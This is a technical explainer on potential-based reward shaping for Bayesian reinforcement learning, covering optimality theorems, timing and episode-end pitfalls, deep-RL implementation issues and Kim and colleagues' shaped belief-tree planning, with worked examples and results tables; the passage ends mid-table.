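A belief potential can help an agent that doesn't plan far ahead. Suppose φ equals the total value in the table and the patient caterpillar looks only one step ahead. At the start, crawling to the bush has a shaped reward of about −5 + 0.95 × 637 − 600 = 0 and eating at the weed has −9, so it goes to the bush. If the bush is bare, crawling back has 0 and staying has −19.7, so it returns. The potential has to reflect what the caterpillar has learned. If it equaled the value of opportunity alone, the caterpillar would also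 go to the bush, but if the bush were bare, staying would have −32 and leaving −72, so it would stay and starve.

Some bonuses from the exploration literature are close to this form. Information gain is the fall in the entropy, or spread, of the agent's beliefs. It is a belief-potential bonus, with φ equal to minus the entropy, only if γ = 1. Other formulations reward the agent for its current belief rather than for changes in belief. For instance, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward in its BAMDP as the task reward plus an intrinsic reward that is a function of the current belief. That definition does not make the intrinsic part cancel over time, so a learner that is optimal for the sum need not be Bayes-optimal for the task.

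*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies shaping on beliefs to uncertainty about the stage of a task. It uses reward machines, which are small diagrams of the stages an agent must pass through, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it. When the signals that mark progress are noisy, the agent has only a belief about which stage it has reached, so the method gives each stage a potential and uses the average under that belief. If three stages have potentials 0, 5 and 10, and the agent puts 70% on the second and 30% on the third, the average is 6.5. If a new signal changes the belief to 20% and 80%, the average rises to 9, and with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 9 − 6.5 = 1.6.

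A potential averaged over the agent's belief encourages progress but not information gathering. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior that an agent expects to have after an observation equals its present belief, so the averaged potential doesn't rise on average when the agent only gains information. The negative entropy of the belief does rise on average with new information, and so does the optimal value whenever the information could change a decision.

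### Why a belief potential keeps the best learner

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a shaping reward keeps the Bayes-optimal learner optimal in every BAMDP if and only if it is potential-based on the BAMDP state. The main application is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer algorithm tries out an inner learner on many tasks drawn from the prior and adjusts it to raise its average return. Under the theorem, potential-based shaping can guide the outer algorithm without changing which inner learner is best.

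The "if" half is the telescoping sum again. Over the first T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀)

If the first term goes to zero, every learner's shaped return is its true return minus φ(h₀), so the ranking of learners stays the same. The equation holds in each possible environment, before averaging over the prior, so shaping keeps the ranking even if the designer's prior is wrong and φ depends on beliefs computed from it. A wrong prior can still make the wrong learner look best, but it would do so without shaping too.

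Everything depends on the final potential shrinking. The paper's definition asks only that φ be a real number for each history, and its proof drops the leftover term without stating a condition. On that definition every bonus whatsoever would qualify. Start with φ(h₀) = 0 and set

φ(h_t) = [F(h_t) + φ(h_{t−1})]/γ

for any F you like. Rearranging gives exactly the required form. This always works because a history has only one predecessor. In an ordinary MDP an agent can reach the same state from several others, and one potential has to fit all of those moves.

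The trick does not make the bonus safe, because the leftover γᵀφ(h_T) then equals the entire discounted bonus. For example, the bonus of 5 for entering B kept an agent shuttling between two states. If we write that bonus this way, its potential passes 5,000 after 50 steps. The potential keeps growing as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover approaches 26.3, the total discounted bonus from shuttling.

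A bounded potential avoids this, and so does one that grows slowly, such as a count of steps, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 100 is below 0.003. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also makes boundedness an explicit assumption for endless tasks, and notes that the BAMDP theorem states no separate condition for tasks that end. For tasks that end, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a more general condition from earlier work on intrinsic rewards. It requires that what is left over at the end not depend, in expectation, on the agent's current action.

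One way to meet that condition is to subtract all the accumulated bonuses on the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is a poor way to treat information, because an agent doesn't forget what it learned when an episode ends. Their objection applies when the same agent continues in the same environment. If the agent stops operating when the episode ends, its knowledge has no further use, and setting the potential of that knowledge to zero is correct.

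The theorem is about how learners rank by the total reward they collect over their lifetimes. Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a claim about the original MDP, where a policy depends only on physical states. For that case, Lidayan and colleagues give a separate theorem that requires the potential to be bounded and never decrease.

### What the converse proves

The "only if" half adapts the 1999 construction, in which an agent chooses between resting at once and making a suspect move first. The candidate potential now depends on the history: φ(h) is minus the discounted total of the shaping rewards that the agent would collect if it went to rest immediately after h and stayed there, earning no true reward. If F comes from a potential whose leftover vanishes, this calculation recovers that potential. If it doesn't, then on some move with true reward r′, from history h₁ to h₂, there is a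 discrepancy

Δ = F(h₂) − γφ(h₂) + φ(h₁)

that isn't zero. The constructed world pays a true reward of r′ + Δ/2 for resting at once and r′ for the suspect move.

| | Rest at once | Suspect move first |
|---|---|---|
| True value | r′ + Δ/2 | r′ |
| Shaped value | r′ + Δ/2 − φ(h₁) | r′ + Δ − φ(h₁) |

Whatever the sign of Δ, shaping reverses the ranking.

The written proof covers fewer cases than the theorem. First, it computes the shaping rewards for resting as if the history recorded a reward of 0 for the first move, although that move earns r′ + Δ/2 in the constructed world. This does not affect bonuses that ignore the size of past rewards, such as a count of states visited, but other bonuses would need a further argument. Second, the proof only treats a bonus that departs from the potential form at the agent's first move. A bonus that departs from it only later would need a longer construction.

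For a designer, it matters more that the prior in this world puts all its weight on one MDP, so the agent has nothing to learn and a Bayes-optimal learner is one that acts optimally. The counterexample shows that a non-potential bonus can't be safe under every prior, but a particular bonus will often do no harm under a particular prior. The direct bonus of 100 for finding out about the bush raises the value of the patient caterpillar's best plan from 600 to 695 without changing the plan. Even for the impatient caterpillar, a bonus below 56.8 wouldn't have changed the best plan.

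### Keeping shaping out of the evidence

In a BAMDP, rewards count towards the return and also give the agent information about which environment it is in. In an ordinary MDP, transitions do not depend on past rewards, so adding a shaping reward does not change the states. In a BAMDP, the state includes the history of rewards, so adding a shaping reward to that history would change the states as well. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add the shaping reward F to the return but not to the history. The agent learns nothing from receiving F, because the designer fixes it in advance as a function of the history.

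To see what happens otherwise, suppose a lever is equally likely to be good or bad. A good lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one does so with probability 0.1, and any other pull gives 0. To encourage the agent to try the lever, the designer uses a potential that rises from 0 to 1.25 with the first pull. With γ = 0.8, the shaping reward for that pull is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

If the pull is a blank, the probability that the lever is good should fall from 0.5 to 0.1 by Bayes' rule. But an agent that records the sum of the two rewards mistakes the resulting 1 for a payout and raises the probability to 0.9. On later pulls the shaping reward is 0.8 × 1.25 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the agent sees either 0.75 or −0.25, which neither kind of lever can produce.

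The telescoping sum cancels the shaping rewards in the return, but this doesn't help here because the agent has already acted on a false belief by then. In effect, the agent is solving a different BAMDP, with different transitions between beliefs.

There are two simple remedies. The agent can receive the true reward and the shaping reward separately and update its beliefs only on the true reward. If it receives only the sum, it can calculate F from the history and subtract it before applying Bayes' rule. The agent must update on the true reward because its prior is over true rewards. A learner without such a prior, such as ordinary Q-learning with a potential on physical states, can learn from the sum directly because it needs only the ranking of actions.

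### Learners that are nearly optimal or short-sighted

Real learners are rarely Bayes-optimal. By the first corollary to the theorem, a learner falls short of the best shaped return by less than ε if and only if it falls short of the best true return by less than ε. This is because shaping lowers the learner's return and the best return by the same amount, φ(h₀). For example, a caterpillar that stays on the weed falls 180 short of the best return with or without shaping.

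A second corollary covers learners with a limited horizon. Consider a learner that maximises its shaped return over the first k steps and may do anything at all afterwards. At the horizon the telescoping sum still has a leftover of up to γᵏφ_max, where φ_max is the largest size of the potential. The learner may give up true reward for the sake of it. It also neglects all true rewards after step k, each of size at most R_max. Together these limit its regret to

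2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max·γ/(1 − γ))

For the patient caterpillar with a potential of at most 100, the bracket is 100 + 150 × 19 = 2,950. The bound is then 3,533 for k = 10, 454 for k = 50 and 35 for k = 100. The bound for k = 10 is uninformative, because even the worst caterpillar, which crawls back and forth forever, earns −100 and so has a regret of only 700. Most of the bound comes from the neglected rewards, which would be neglected even without shaping. At k = 100, the potential accounts for 1.2 of the 35. If a learner can't distinguish returns that differ by less than 1, a potential of this size stops affecting its choices once k reaches 104.

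The bound also doesn't reflect how good the potential is. A potential equal to the optimal value has a φ_max of 3,000 here, which roughly doubles the bound, but a caterpillar that used it and replanned at every step would need to look only one step ahead. The corollary doesn't capture this benefit because it assumes a single plan with no sensible behavior after it ends.

### A test with two levers

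Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a small meta-learning problem. Each task has two levers, or arms. One arm, chosen at random, gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The inner learner, which gets ten pulls per task, is a recurrent neural network, so it can carry information from one pull to the next. Its inputs are the last arm pulled, the resulting reward and the number of pulls left. The outer algorithm, a standard method called A2C, adjusts the network over many tasks.

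Without shaping, the early inner learners switched between arms too much, and the outer algorithm was slow to correct this. The experimenters therefore set the potential to the number of times the learner had pulled the first arm that paid, which favours staying with a successful arm. Only the outer algorithm received the shaping rewards, while the inner learner received the true payouts. Regret, averaged over ten random seeds, fell sooner with shaping, and the learners still converged to the optimal strategy.

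The experimenters then added the same count directly to the reward as a bonus. The outer algorithm settled on a learner that stuck too rigidly with the first winning arm and never reached the optimal regret. One more pull of the favoured arm raises the bonus by 1 on that pull and on every later one, while switching arms raises the expected payout by at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per pull. A learner that maximises the sum of payout and bonus will therefore keep pulling the first winning arm, even if it is the bad arm and every later pull yields nothing.

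We can estimate the damage from the payout probabilities. A learner that pulls whichever arm is more likely to pay until one does, and then never switches, ends up with the bad arm about 6% of the time. Its expected regret over ten pulls is about 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the Bayes-optimal learner and 4 for random pulling.

The potential version depended on the experimenters setting φ to zero after the tenth pull, when knowledge is worthless because no pulls are left. If they had left the count in place, the first winner would have had a shaping advantage of 0.8 on the last pull, given their discount factor of 0.8. That is as much as the learner could gain by switching, even if it were certain that the other arm was better.

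The experiment supports the theorem, but only in an easy case. The experimenters picked the potential after seeing which way the unshaped learners erred. And because the two payout probabilities add up to 1, a payout from one arm is exactly as strong evidence as a blank from the other. Pulling either arm is therefore equally informative, so the Bayes-optimal strategy is always to pull the arm that currently looks better. Unlike the caterpillar when it leaves the weed, the learner never has to give up expected reward for information.

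## Whether the final policy is optimal in the true environment

The two-lever experiment used an outer algorithm to search for good learners, but most reinforcement learning doesn't have one. An ordinary learner, such as Q-learning, improves a policy that depends only on the physical state, and people care whether that policy ends up optimal in the true MDP. The theorem about BAMDPs doesn't answer that question, because it ranks learners by lifetime reward.

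The 1999 theorem is about the final policy, but its proof assumes that each state has one fixed potential. A belief potential can assign the same state a value of 4 on one visit and 6 on the next if the agent learns something in between. To a learner that tracks only physical states, the shaping reward for the same move then seems to change over time.

### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing potential is safe under a condition on timing. Let Φ(s,t) be the potential of state s at time t. The shaping reward has to be

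F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The potential subtracted on leaving a state must be the one credited on arrival, even if that state's potential has changed in the meantime. The sum then telescopes as before, and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,t). The correction is the same for every action in s because the potential was already fixed when the agent chose.

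Some earlier work held that an agent can't settle on a policy until the potential has settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps, each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Whenever the agent entered a state, they drew a new random potential for it, either between 0 and 50 or, in another version, between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on average favours moving away from the goal. These potentials never settled, but over 100 repetitions the agents still learned the 41-step route. They took longer than agents without shaping, as expected with useless or misleading advice.

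The potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to take, because shaping could then make a worse action look better. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 8 and have potentials of 5 and 1, their shaped values are 5 and 7. A learner can correct this by adding the potentials back before it compares actions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that turned arbitrary advice into action-dependent potentials that change over time. Behboudian and colleagues then proved that this method does not preserve the optimal policy in general.

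### Updating the belief too early

A program that uses a belief potential can easily break the timing condition. Suppose the agent leaves state s with belief b, arrives in s′, and updates its belief to b′ from what it observes. The correct shaping reward is γΦ_b′(s′) − Φ_b(s). If the program updates the belief first and then uses b′ for both potentials, it computes γΦ_b′(s′) − Φ_b′(s) instead.

Devlin and Kudenko don't discuss beliefs, but the size of the error follows from their formula. Subtract the correct shaping reward from the computed one and discount the difference back to the start:

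γᵗ[Φ_b(s) − Φ_b′(s)]

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and state s has a potential of 2 under one and 6 under the other. If the agent uses the posterior mean as its potential, Φ_b(s) is 4. An action that reveals the truth changes Φ_b(s) to 2 or 6, so the error, ignoring the discount, is either 4 − 2 = +2 or 4 − 6 = −2. The average error under the agent's own prior is zero. This also holds for weaker evidence, because the expected posterior mean after new evidence equals the current one. If the prior is correct, the error therefore doesn't change any learner's expected return, and the Bayes-optimal learner remains the best.

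In a particular true MDP, however, only one of the hypotheses holds. If it is the one with the potential of 6, the revealing action always loses 2, while an action that reveals nothing loses nothing. If the revealing action is really worth 1 more than the other, it now appears to be worth 1 less.

An agent that remembers what it learned incurs this loss only once. After that, b and b′ are the same and the error is zero, so a learner that keeps exploring can still reach the optimal policy. The loss recurs if the belief resets every episode. For example, suppose a robot begins each day believing that a door is equally likely to be open or closed, when it is always open. If the open door has the higher potential, the robot can learn to avoid checking.

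For other potentials, the error doesn't average to zero even under the agent's prior. Suppose the potential is the negative entropy of the belief. With two equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is 1 bit, and it falls to 0 once the agent knows the truth. At γ = 1, the shaping reward for learning the truth should be 0 − (−1) = 1, but using the updated belief in both terms gives 0 − 0 = 0. The program can avoid these errors by storing the potential it credited on arrival and subtracting that same number on departure.

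### The potential left over when an episode ends

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums over infinitely many steps, so the last potential vanishes. Training usually runs in episodes, however, and an episode of N steps leaves a term γᴺΦ(s_N) that depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

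Grześ had previously suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but then the second-last state's potential is left over instead. His 2017 solution sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The rule also works for potentials that change over time, so a posterior-mean potential with correct timing and a final value of zero leaves the ranking of policies within each episode unchanged.

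Forbes and colleagues start from exploration bonuses that were not designed as potentials. Their method pays the bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it on the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. If F₀, F₁, … are the bonuses, the final deduction is

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ

The discounted bonuses and the deduction add up to zero in every episode. The proof that the optimal policy stays optimal assumes that a bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. Most exploration bonuses meet this assumption, but "empowerment" does not, because it rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions would have a large influence.

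The deduction can be very large. In an episode of 100 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction on the last step of 2.7 if γ = 0.99, and about 34,000 if γ = 0.9. For a while, the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, although these are often the ones it should explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction averages about zero.

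They tested both versions in a small grid world, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It receives a reward only for reaching the goal. The exploration bonus for a state was α divided by the number of visits to it in that episode. The table shows the average number of steps per episode after the agent converged, with the training time in brackets.

| Extra reward | Small bonus (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) | Large bonus (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) |
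|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95 million steps) | Did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| Bonus with final deduction | 37.1 (2.29 million) | Did not converge |
| The same, with the average subtracted | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

The version with the plain deduction failed in the harder setting despite its proof of policy invariance. The proof establishes which policy is best under the shaped reward, but not that the learner will find it. In a second test, on a grid with a cliff, this version again never reached the goal, while the version with the average subtracted did as well as learning without a bonus.

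Lidayan and colleagues object to such deductions because information keeps its value after an episode ends. Their objection concerns only the guidance that the bonuses give the agent. The bonuses in each episode still add up to zero, so they don't change how learners rank over a lifetime. Forbes and colleagues see the late deduction as useful because the agent pursues the bonus at first and only later learns that the bonus adds nothing in the long run.

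Setting the final potential to zero can be worse for a learner judged over its lifetime. Suppose the potential is the number of levers tried so far, and the count carries over between episodes. Because the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to minus the count at its start. A learner that has tried 50 levers therefore loses 50 in the next episode, while one that has tried 10 loses 10. Within an episode, the starting count is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't affect whether the final policy is optimal. Over a lifetime, though, learners that have tried more levers lose more, so the learner with the best shaped return may not be the Bayes-optimal one.

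### Potentials that never decrease

Lidayan and colleagues instead let the potential carry over from one episode to the next, and accept that the shaping rewards don't fully cancel within each episode. Their theorem applies to potentials that are bounded and never decrease during training. For any such potential and any ε > 0, there is a training step H after which a policy that maximises the shaped return has a true return within ε of the best possible.

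For an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaped return is

G′ = G − φ(h_t) + γᴺφ(h_{t+N})

The first potential is the same for every policy, so only the second can favour one policy over another. The second potential never decreases and is bounded above, so it converges. From some point on it can't rise by ε again, and the advantage it gives to the learner's chosen policy is smaller than ε.

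This promises only that the policy will eventually be approximately optimal, with no rate. The potential may stand still for a million steps and then jump when the agent stumbles on a new region. A designer who knows the ceiling φ_max can get more from the same equation. A policy that maximises the shaped return falls short of the best true return by at most

γᴺ[φ_max − φ(h_t)]

For example, if the agent has tried 97 of 100 levers, γ is 0.99 and episodes last 200 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.134 × 3, or about 0.4.

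The proof also assumes that the learner goes on to follow the policies being considered. If a learner gets stuck after trying 60 levers, its potential stops changing, but a policy that tries the other 40 would still raise the potential and might have the best shaped return for that reason. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an optimal policy for a learner that stops exploring too early.

The proof also needs all episodes to have the same length. At γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 10 contributes a final term of 3.7 to the discounted return if the episode ends after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it ends after 200. An agent could therefore gain by ending the episode early, even by falling off a cliff. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding all the shaping rewards that would have followed if the history had stayed unchanged until the usual end.

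A count of visited states and a record such as the greatest distance reached never decrease. Lidayan and colleagues also include information gain, but a posterior can become less certain. If surprising evidence lowers an agent's confidence from 90% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit and the potential falls. Using the greatest certainty reached so far would avoid this. A posterior-mean potential can also rise or fall, so it needs to be zero at the end of each episode instead.

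### Tests with levers and a car

Lidayan and colleagues tested potentials of this kind on two tasks. In the first, one of 100 levers pays 10 and the others pay nothing. The learner was DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, and γ was 0.9. The potential was the number of different levers tried. Once the learner has tried n levers, the shaping reward is 0.9(n + 1) − n for a new lever and 0.9n − n for an old one, so a new lever has an immediate advantage of 0.9. Over 32 runs, shaped learners tried more levers on average than unshaped ones, which relied on random pulls, and the shaped learners still settled on the lever that pays.

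A third group received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. If they pulled ten different levers in a row, the bonus came to about 23 per step (with natural logarithms), more than twice what the right lever pays. These learners kept switching between the right lever and the others.

In the second task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope, and must first go up the opposite slope to gain speed. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The learner was PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. The experimenters first added a bonus at each step of four times the car's distance from the valley's lowest point. The car got further up the slopes early in training but then learned to avoid the flag, because any step spent more than 0.25 from the lowest point gave a positive total reward, and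 reaching the flag would have ended the episode.

They then used the distance as an ordinary potential on physical states. That preserved the optimal policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost shaping reward whenever it rolled back to gather speed. Finally, they used the greatest distance reached so far, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. They smoothed this record so that one lucky step moved it only halfway to the new value. Over ten runs, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping and didn't learn to avoid it.

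Neither potential came from a Bayesian posterior, and each suited its task well. Both also have a low maximum, since there are only 100 levers and the valley is narrow. In a large world, a count of visited states could keep rising throughout training, and training might end before H.

Bonuses that rise and fall are harder to turn into potentials. For the curiosity bonus that causes the noisy-TV problem, Lidayan and colleagues propose two potentials. One is a fixed model's prediction error in each state, and the other is the best accuracy a learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. The designer may refresh the fixed model only between episodes, and must keep the set of transitions unchanged long enough for the accuracy to level off. In an eight-state world with a noisy TV, a Q-learner with a large enough ordinary curiosity bonus ended up watching the TV. With the two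 potentials, it found the reward faster than it did without any bonus.

### Replay buffers, learned values and rescaled rewards

The proofs treat returns as exact sums, but deep reinforcement learning estimates them with neural networks and often processes the rewards first. Bahrpeyma's survey of August 2026 compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards adapt during training. It treats the guarantees as conditional once a system uses replay buffers, learned value estimates or reward normalisation. We can see from the telescoping sum how each of these can undermine the guarantees.

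A replay buffer stores past transitions so that the learner can train on them again. This does no harm if the potential is fixed, but if it changes, the buffer may hold shaping rewards from different times. Suppose action A is worth 10 and the agent last tried it when the state's potential was 6, while action B is worth 8 and the agent last tried it when the potential was 2. The shaped values estimated from the buffer are then 10 − 6 = 4 for A and 8 − 2 = 6 for B, so B looks better until the agent tries both again.

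Devlin and Kudenko describe a similar temporary change in the ranking of actions when they prove that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a set of starting Q-values. They expect this change to affect only exploration if the usual conditions for convergence hold. These include trying every action in every state infinitely often, which a finite training run can only approximate.

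In the lever task, the gap could be large. The first lever the agent tries gets a shaping reward of 0.9, while every pull after the agent has tried all 100 gets −10. If the buffer keeps the old shaping reward, an empty lever pulled first (0.9) looks better than the rewarding lever pulled now (10 − 10 = 0). Another pull of the empty lever would give the network its current reward of −10. In that experiment, DQN trained on its whole history and still found the right lever, but such mistakes are easy to correct with only one state and 100 actions.

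The learner can avoid stale rewards by storing only the transitions and recomputing the shaping from its current belief. This puts the current belief in both terms, which was the mistake described earlier. In that case, the learner added a state's potential under one belief and subtracted it under the next. Recomputing is safe here because the same belief applies to every transition in the batch, so each state has only one potential.

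Learned value estimates cause a different delay. Many algorithms add up rewards for n steps and use a network, the critic, to estimate the rest. Under shaping, the critic should estimate V(s_n) − Φ(s_n), where the −Φ(s_n) term cancels the potential left over from the n steps. If the potential has just risen from 4 to 6 but the critic still reflects the old value, an error of 2γⁿ remains, and the agent is drawn to states whose potential has recently risen. The error stays small if the potential changes slowly compared with how fast the critic learns. How slowly it must change is an open question, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the rate of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

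A critic also changes how to handle the potential at a time limit. Grześ's rule assumes that the learner gives the last state a value of zero. If the learner instead uses the critic's estimate of the value of continuing, the potential should stay in place, because that estimate already cancels it.

Reward normalisation usually means dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread. A constant divisor is harmless, but a changing one can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. If the divisor rises from 1 to 2 between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, a potential of 6 adds 6 on arrival but subtracts only 3 on departure, a net gain of 3. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can do lasting damage. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential rises by 1 on each of the first five steps of a loop and falls by 5 on the sixth. The shaping rewards add up to zero, but clipping turns the −5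 into −1, so each lap gives the agent a total of 4 and it may circle forever. Designers can prevent both problems by normalising or clipping only the true reward and adding the shaping reward afterwards.

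## Potentials computed from the posterior during planning

In the lever and car tests, people chose the potentials using their knowledge of what counts as progress in those tasks. An agent with a posterior can instead compute a potential from the value of each state in the worlds it still considers possible. Kim and colleagues did this in 2015 for planning in a BAMDP. They assumed that the agent knows the reward function and is unsure only of the transitions, so their results must be extended to cover uncertain rewards.

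### Searching a tree of beliefs

Before each action, the agent builds a tree of possible futures. The root is its current state and belief ⟨s,b⟩. Each action leads to several possible next states, each with its own updated belief b′. The full tree is far too large, so the agent explores part of it and relies on rough bounds for the rest. Every node at the edge of the tree has an upper bound U and a lower bound L on its Bayes-optimal value. The agent passes these back towards the root:

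U(⟨s,b⟩,a) = Σₛ′ T_b(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γU(s′,b′)]

Here T_b is the average transition probability under belief b, and L follows the same rule. To choose which edge node to expand next, the search follows the action with the highest upper bound at each node. Among the edge nodes it can reach this way, it picks the one with the largest value of

γᵈ × (probability of reaching the node) × (U − L)

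where d is the node's depth. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound at the root. As the tree grows, the gap between the bounds at the root shrinks to zero.

With sparse rewards, the initial bounds are loose and give the search little direction. Kim and colleagues therefore add γΦ(s′,b′) − Φ(s,b) to every reward in the tree. Since shaping lowers the optimal value of a node by Φ(s,b), it seems natural to subtract Φ(s,b) from both of its initial bounds. Their Theorem 1 shows that this cancels the effect of shaping on the search. The gap U − L stays the same, and for each possible next state the upper bound of an action becomes

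R + γΦ(s′,b′) − Φ(s,b) + γ[U(s′,b′) − Φ(s′,b′)] = R + γU(s′,b′) − Φ(s,b)

This value is lower by Φ(s,b) for every action, so the search expands the same nodes as it would without shaping. The reason is that a potential acts as an initial guess about values, as Wiewiora showed for Q-learning, and subtracting it from the starting values removes that guess.

Their solution is to keep starting the lower bound at L − Φ(s,b) but start the upper bound at U − Φ_min, where Φ_min is the smallest potential anywhere. This upper bound is looser but still valid. An action's upper bound now includes an extra γ[Φ(s′,b′) − Φ_min], which draws the search towards promising states. The potential still cancels in the lower bounds, which determine the agent's final choice.

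Suppose γ = 0.9 and the root has two actions without immediate reward, one leading to X and the other to Y. The potentials are 4 at the root, 2 at X and 6 at Y, and Φ_min is 2. Without shaping, the bounds at both X and Y are 0 and 10.

| Bound at the root | Action leading to X | Action leading to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, no shaping | 9 | 9 |
| Upper, Φ subtracted from both bounds | 5 | 5 |
| Upper, asymmetric bounds | 5 | 8.6 |
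| Lower, asymmetric bounds | −4 | −4 |

The search now looks beyond Y first, but the agent won't prefer Y in its final choice until the search finds real reward there. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any given tree, shaping does not change which action has the best lower bound. Shaping can still lead to a better action, because it changes which tree the search builds in the time available, and that tree may be a better one.

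### Two potentials and a missing table

The ideal potential would be the Bayes-optimal value, which is what the agent is trying to find. Kim and colleagues propose two substitutes. For the first, the agent samples K MDPs from its belief, solves each one, and averages their optimal values:

Φ(s,b) = Σₖ wₖ(b) V\*ₖ(s)

The weights start at 1/K. After each transition, the agent multiplies wₖ by the probability of that transition under the k-th MDP, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

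The second potential is the optimal value of a single optimistic MDP, which uses the average transition probabilities and adds a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus is used only to compute the potential, so it guides the search without becoming part of the return the agent maximises.

Solving MDPs takes time, so the agent recomputes either potential only about ten times per run, and each recomputation changes the potential. Kim and colleagues point out that the optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the same pair ⟨s,b⟩ always gets the same potential. They proposed a table to store the potential of every pair the search encountered. They left it out of the experiments to save time, because the search performed well without it and fewer than 10% of lookups found a stored pair. The experiments therefore did not enforce the condition for invariance.

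Without the table, old and new potentials can mix in one tree, which causes the same kind of error as a critic that lags behind a changing potential. Such errors were probably rare because there were so few recomputations, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Results on small worlds

In the experiments, each planner had 0.1 seconds of computing time per step. In GRID10, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, then starts again. In MAZE, which has 264 states, the agent collects flags on the way to a goal. In DOUBLE-LOOP, it can complete an easy loop for a reward of 1 or a harder one for a reward of 2.

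Kim and colleagues used a flat prior over transitions, under which all states are equally likely outcomes of an action, and a sparse prior, under which each action probably has only a few outcomes. The table shows average total rewards. "Naive bounds" is a similar search that starts from the largest and smallest possible returns, and BAMCP is a planner that estimates values by random simulation.

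| Task and prior | BAMCP | Naive bounds | Better bounds, no shaping | Sampled-MDP potential | Optimistic potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID10, flat | 5.14 | 9.04 | 21.40 | 24.47 | 28.19 |
| MAZE, flat | 133.59 | 139.46 | 772.24 | 786.48 | 936.80 |
| DOUBLE-LOOP, flat | 387.17 | 286.47 | 297.47 | 305.27 | 299.59 |
| GRID10, sparse | 16.72 | 10.36 | 33.92 | 36.11 | 36.33 |
| MAZE, sparse | 377.09 | 151.57 | 951.61 | 961.74 | 966.73 |
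| DOUBLE-LOOP, sparse | 282.70 | 248.71 | 247.19 | 250.16 | 248.79 |

With the flat prior, the optimistic potential raised the total by 32% in GRID10 and 21% in MAZE. With the sparse prior, the gains were only 7% and just under 2%. Shaping helps less when the prior already fits the world. Better bounds contributed more than shaping did. In MAZE with the flat prior, they raised the total from 139 to 772, and shaping then raised it to 937.

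With the flat prior, the sampled-MDP potential performed much worse than the optimistic one. One likely reason is that it doesn't reward the search for exploring unfamiliar parts of the environment. The comparison also somewhat favours the optimistic potential, because the experimenters tried six bonus sizes and kept the best for each task.

Kim and colleagues describe shaping as best in every task except DOUBLE-LOOP. Their results include another exception: in CHAIN, the smallest task, the search with naive bounds had the highest average with the sparse prior (2,985 against 2,943 for the better potential), although the margins of error overlap.

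To understand the DOUBLE-LOOP result, Kim and colleagues ran a further test with two levers that give a reward with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, where they could compute the Bayes-optimal policy accurately. When the prior favoured the wrong lever, BAMCP collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal policy, while the shaped search matched that policy in two cases out of three. They had tuned BAMCP's exploration setting to the problem, which allowed it to override the bad prior, and they believe the same happened in DOUBLE-LOOP. A Bayes-optimal learner is best on average over its prior, so a well-tuned planner can beat it in a particular environment. High total rewards in a few fixed environments therefore don't show that a planner is close to Bayes-optimal.

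### The sampled-value potential with unknown rewards

The sampled-MDP potential extends easily to unknown rewards. The agent samples a reward function with each set of transitions, then updates the samples' weights using the true rewards and next states it observes. By the theorem on belief potentials, shaping does not change the Bayes-optimal learner if the potential is bounded and always assigns the same value to the same belief.

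For the patient caterpillar, whose bush has food with probability 0.1, the potential compares with the Bayes-optimal value as follows.

| Place | If the bush has food | If it is bare | Sampled-value potential | Bayes-optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
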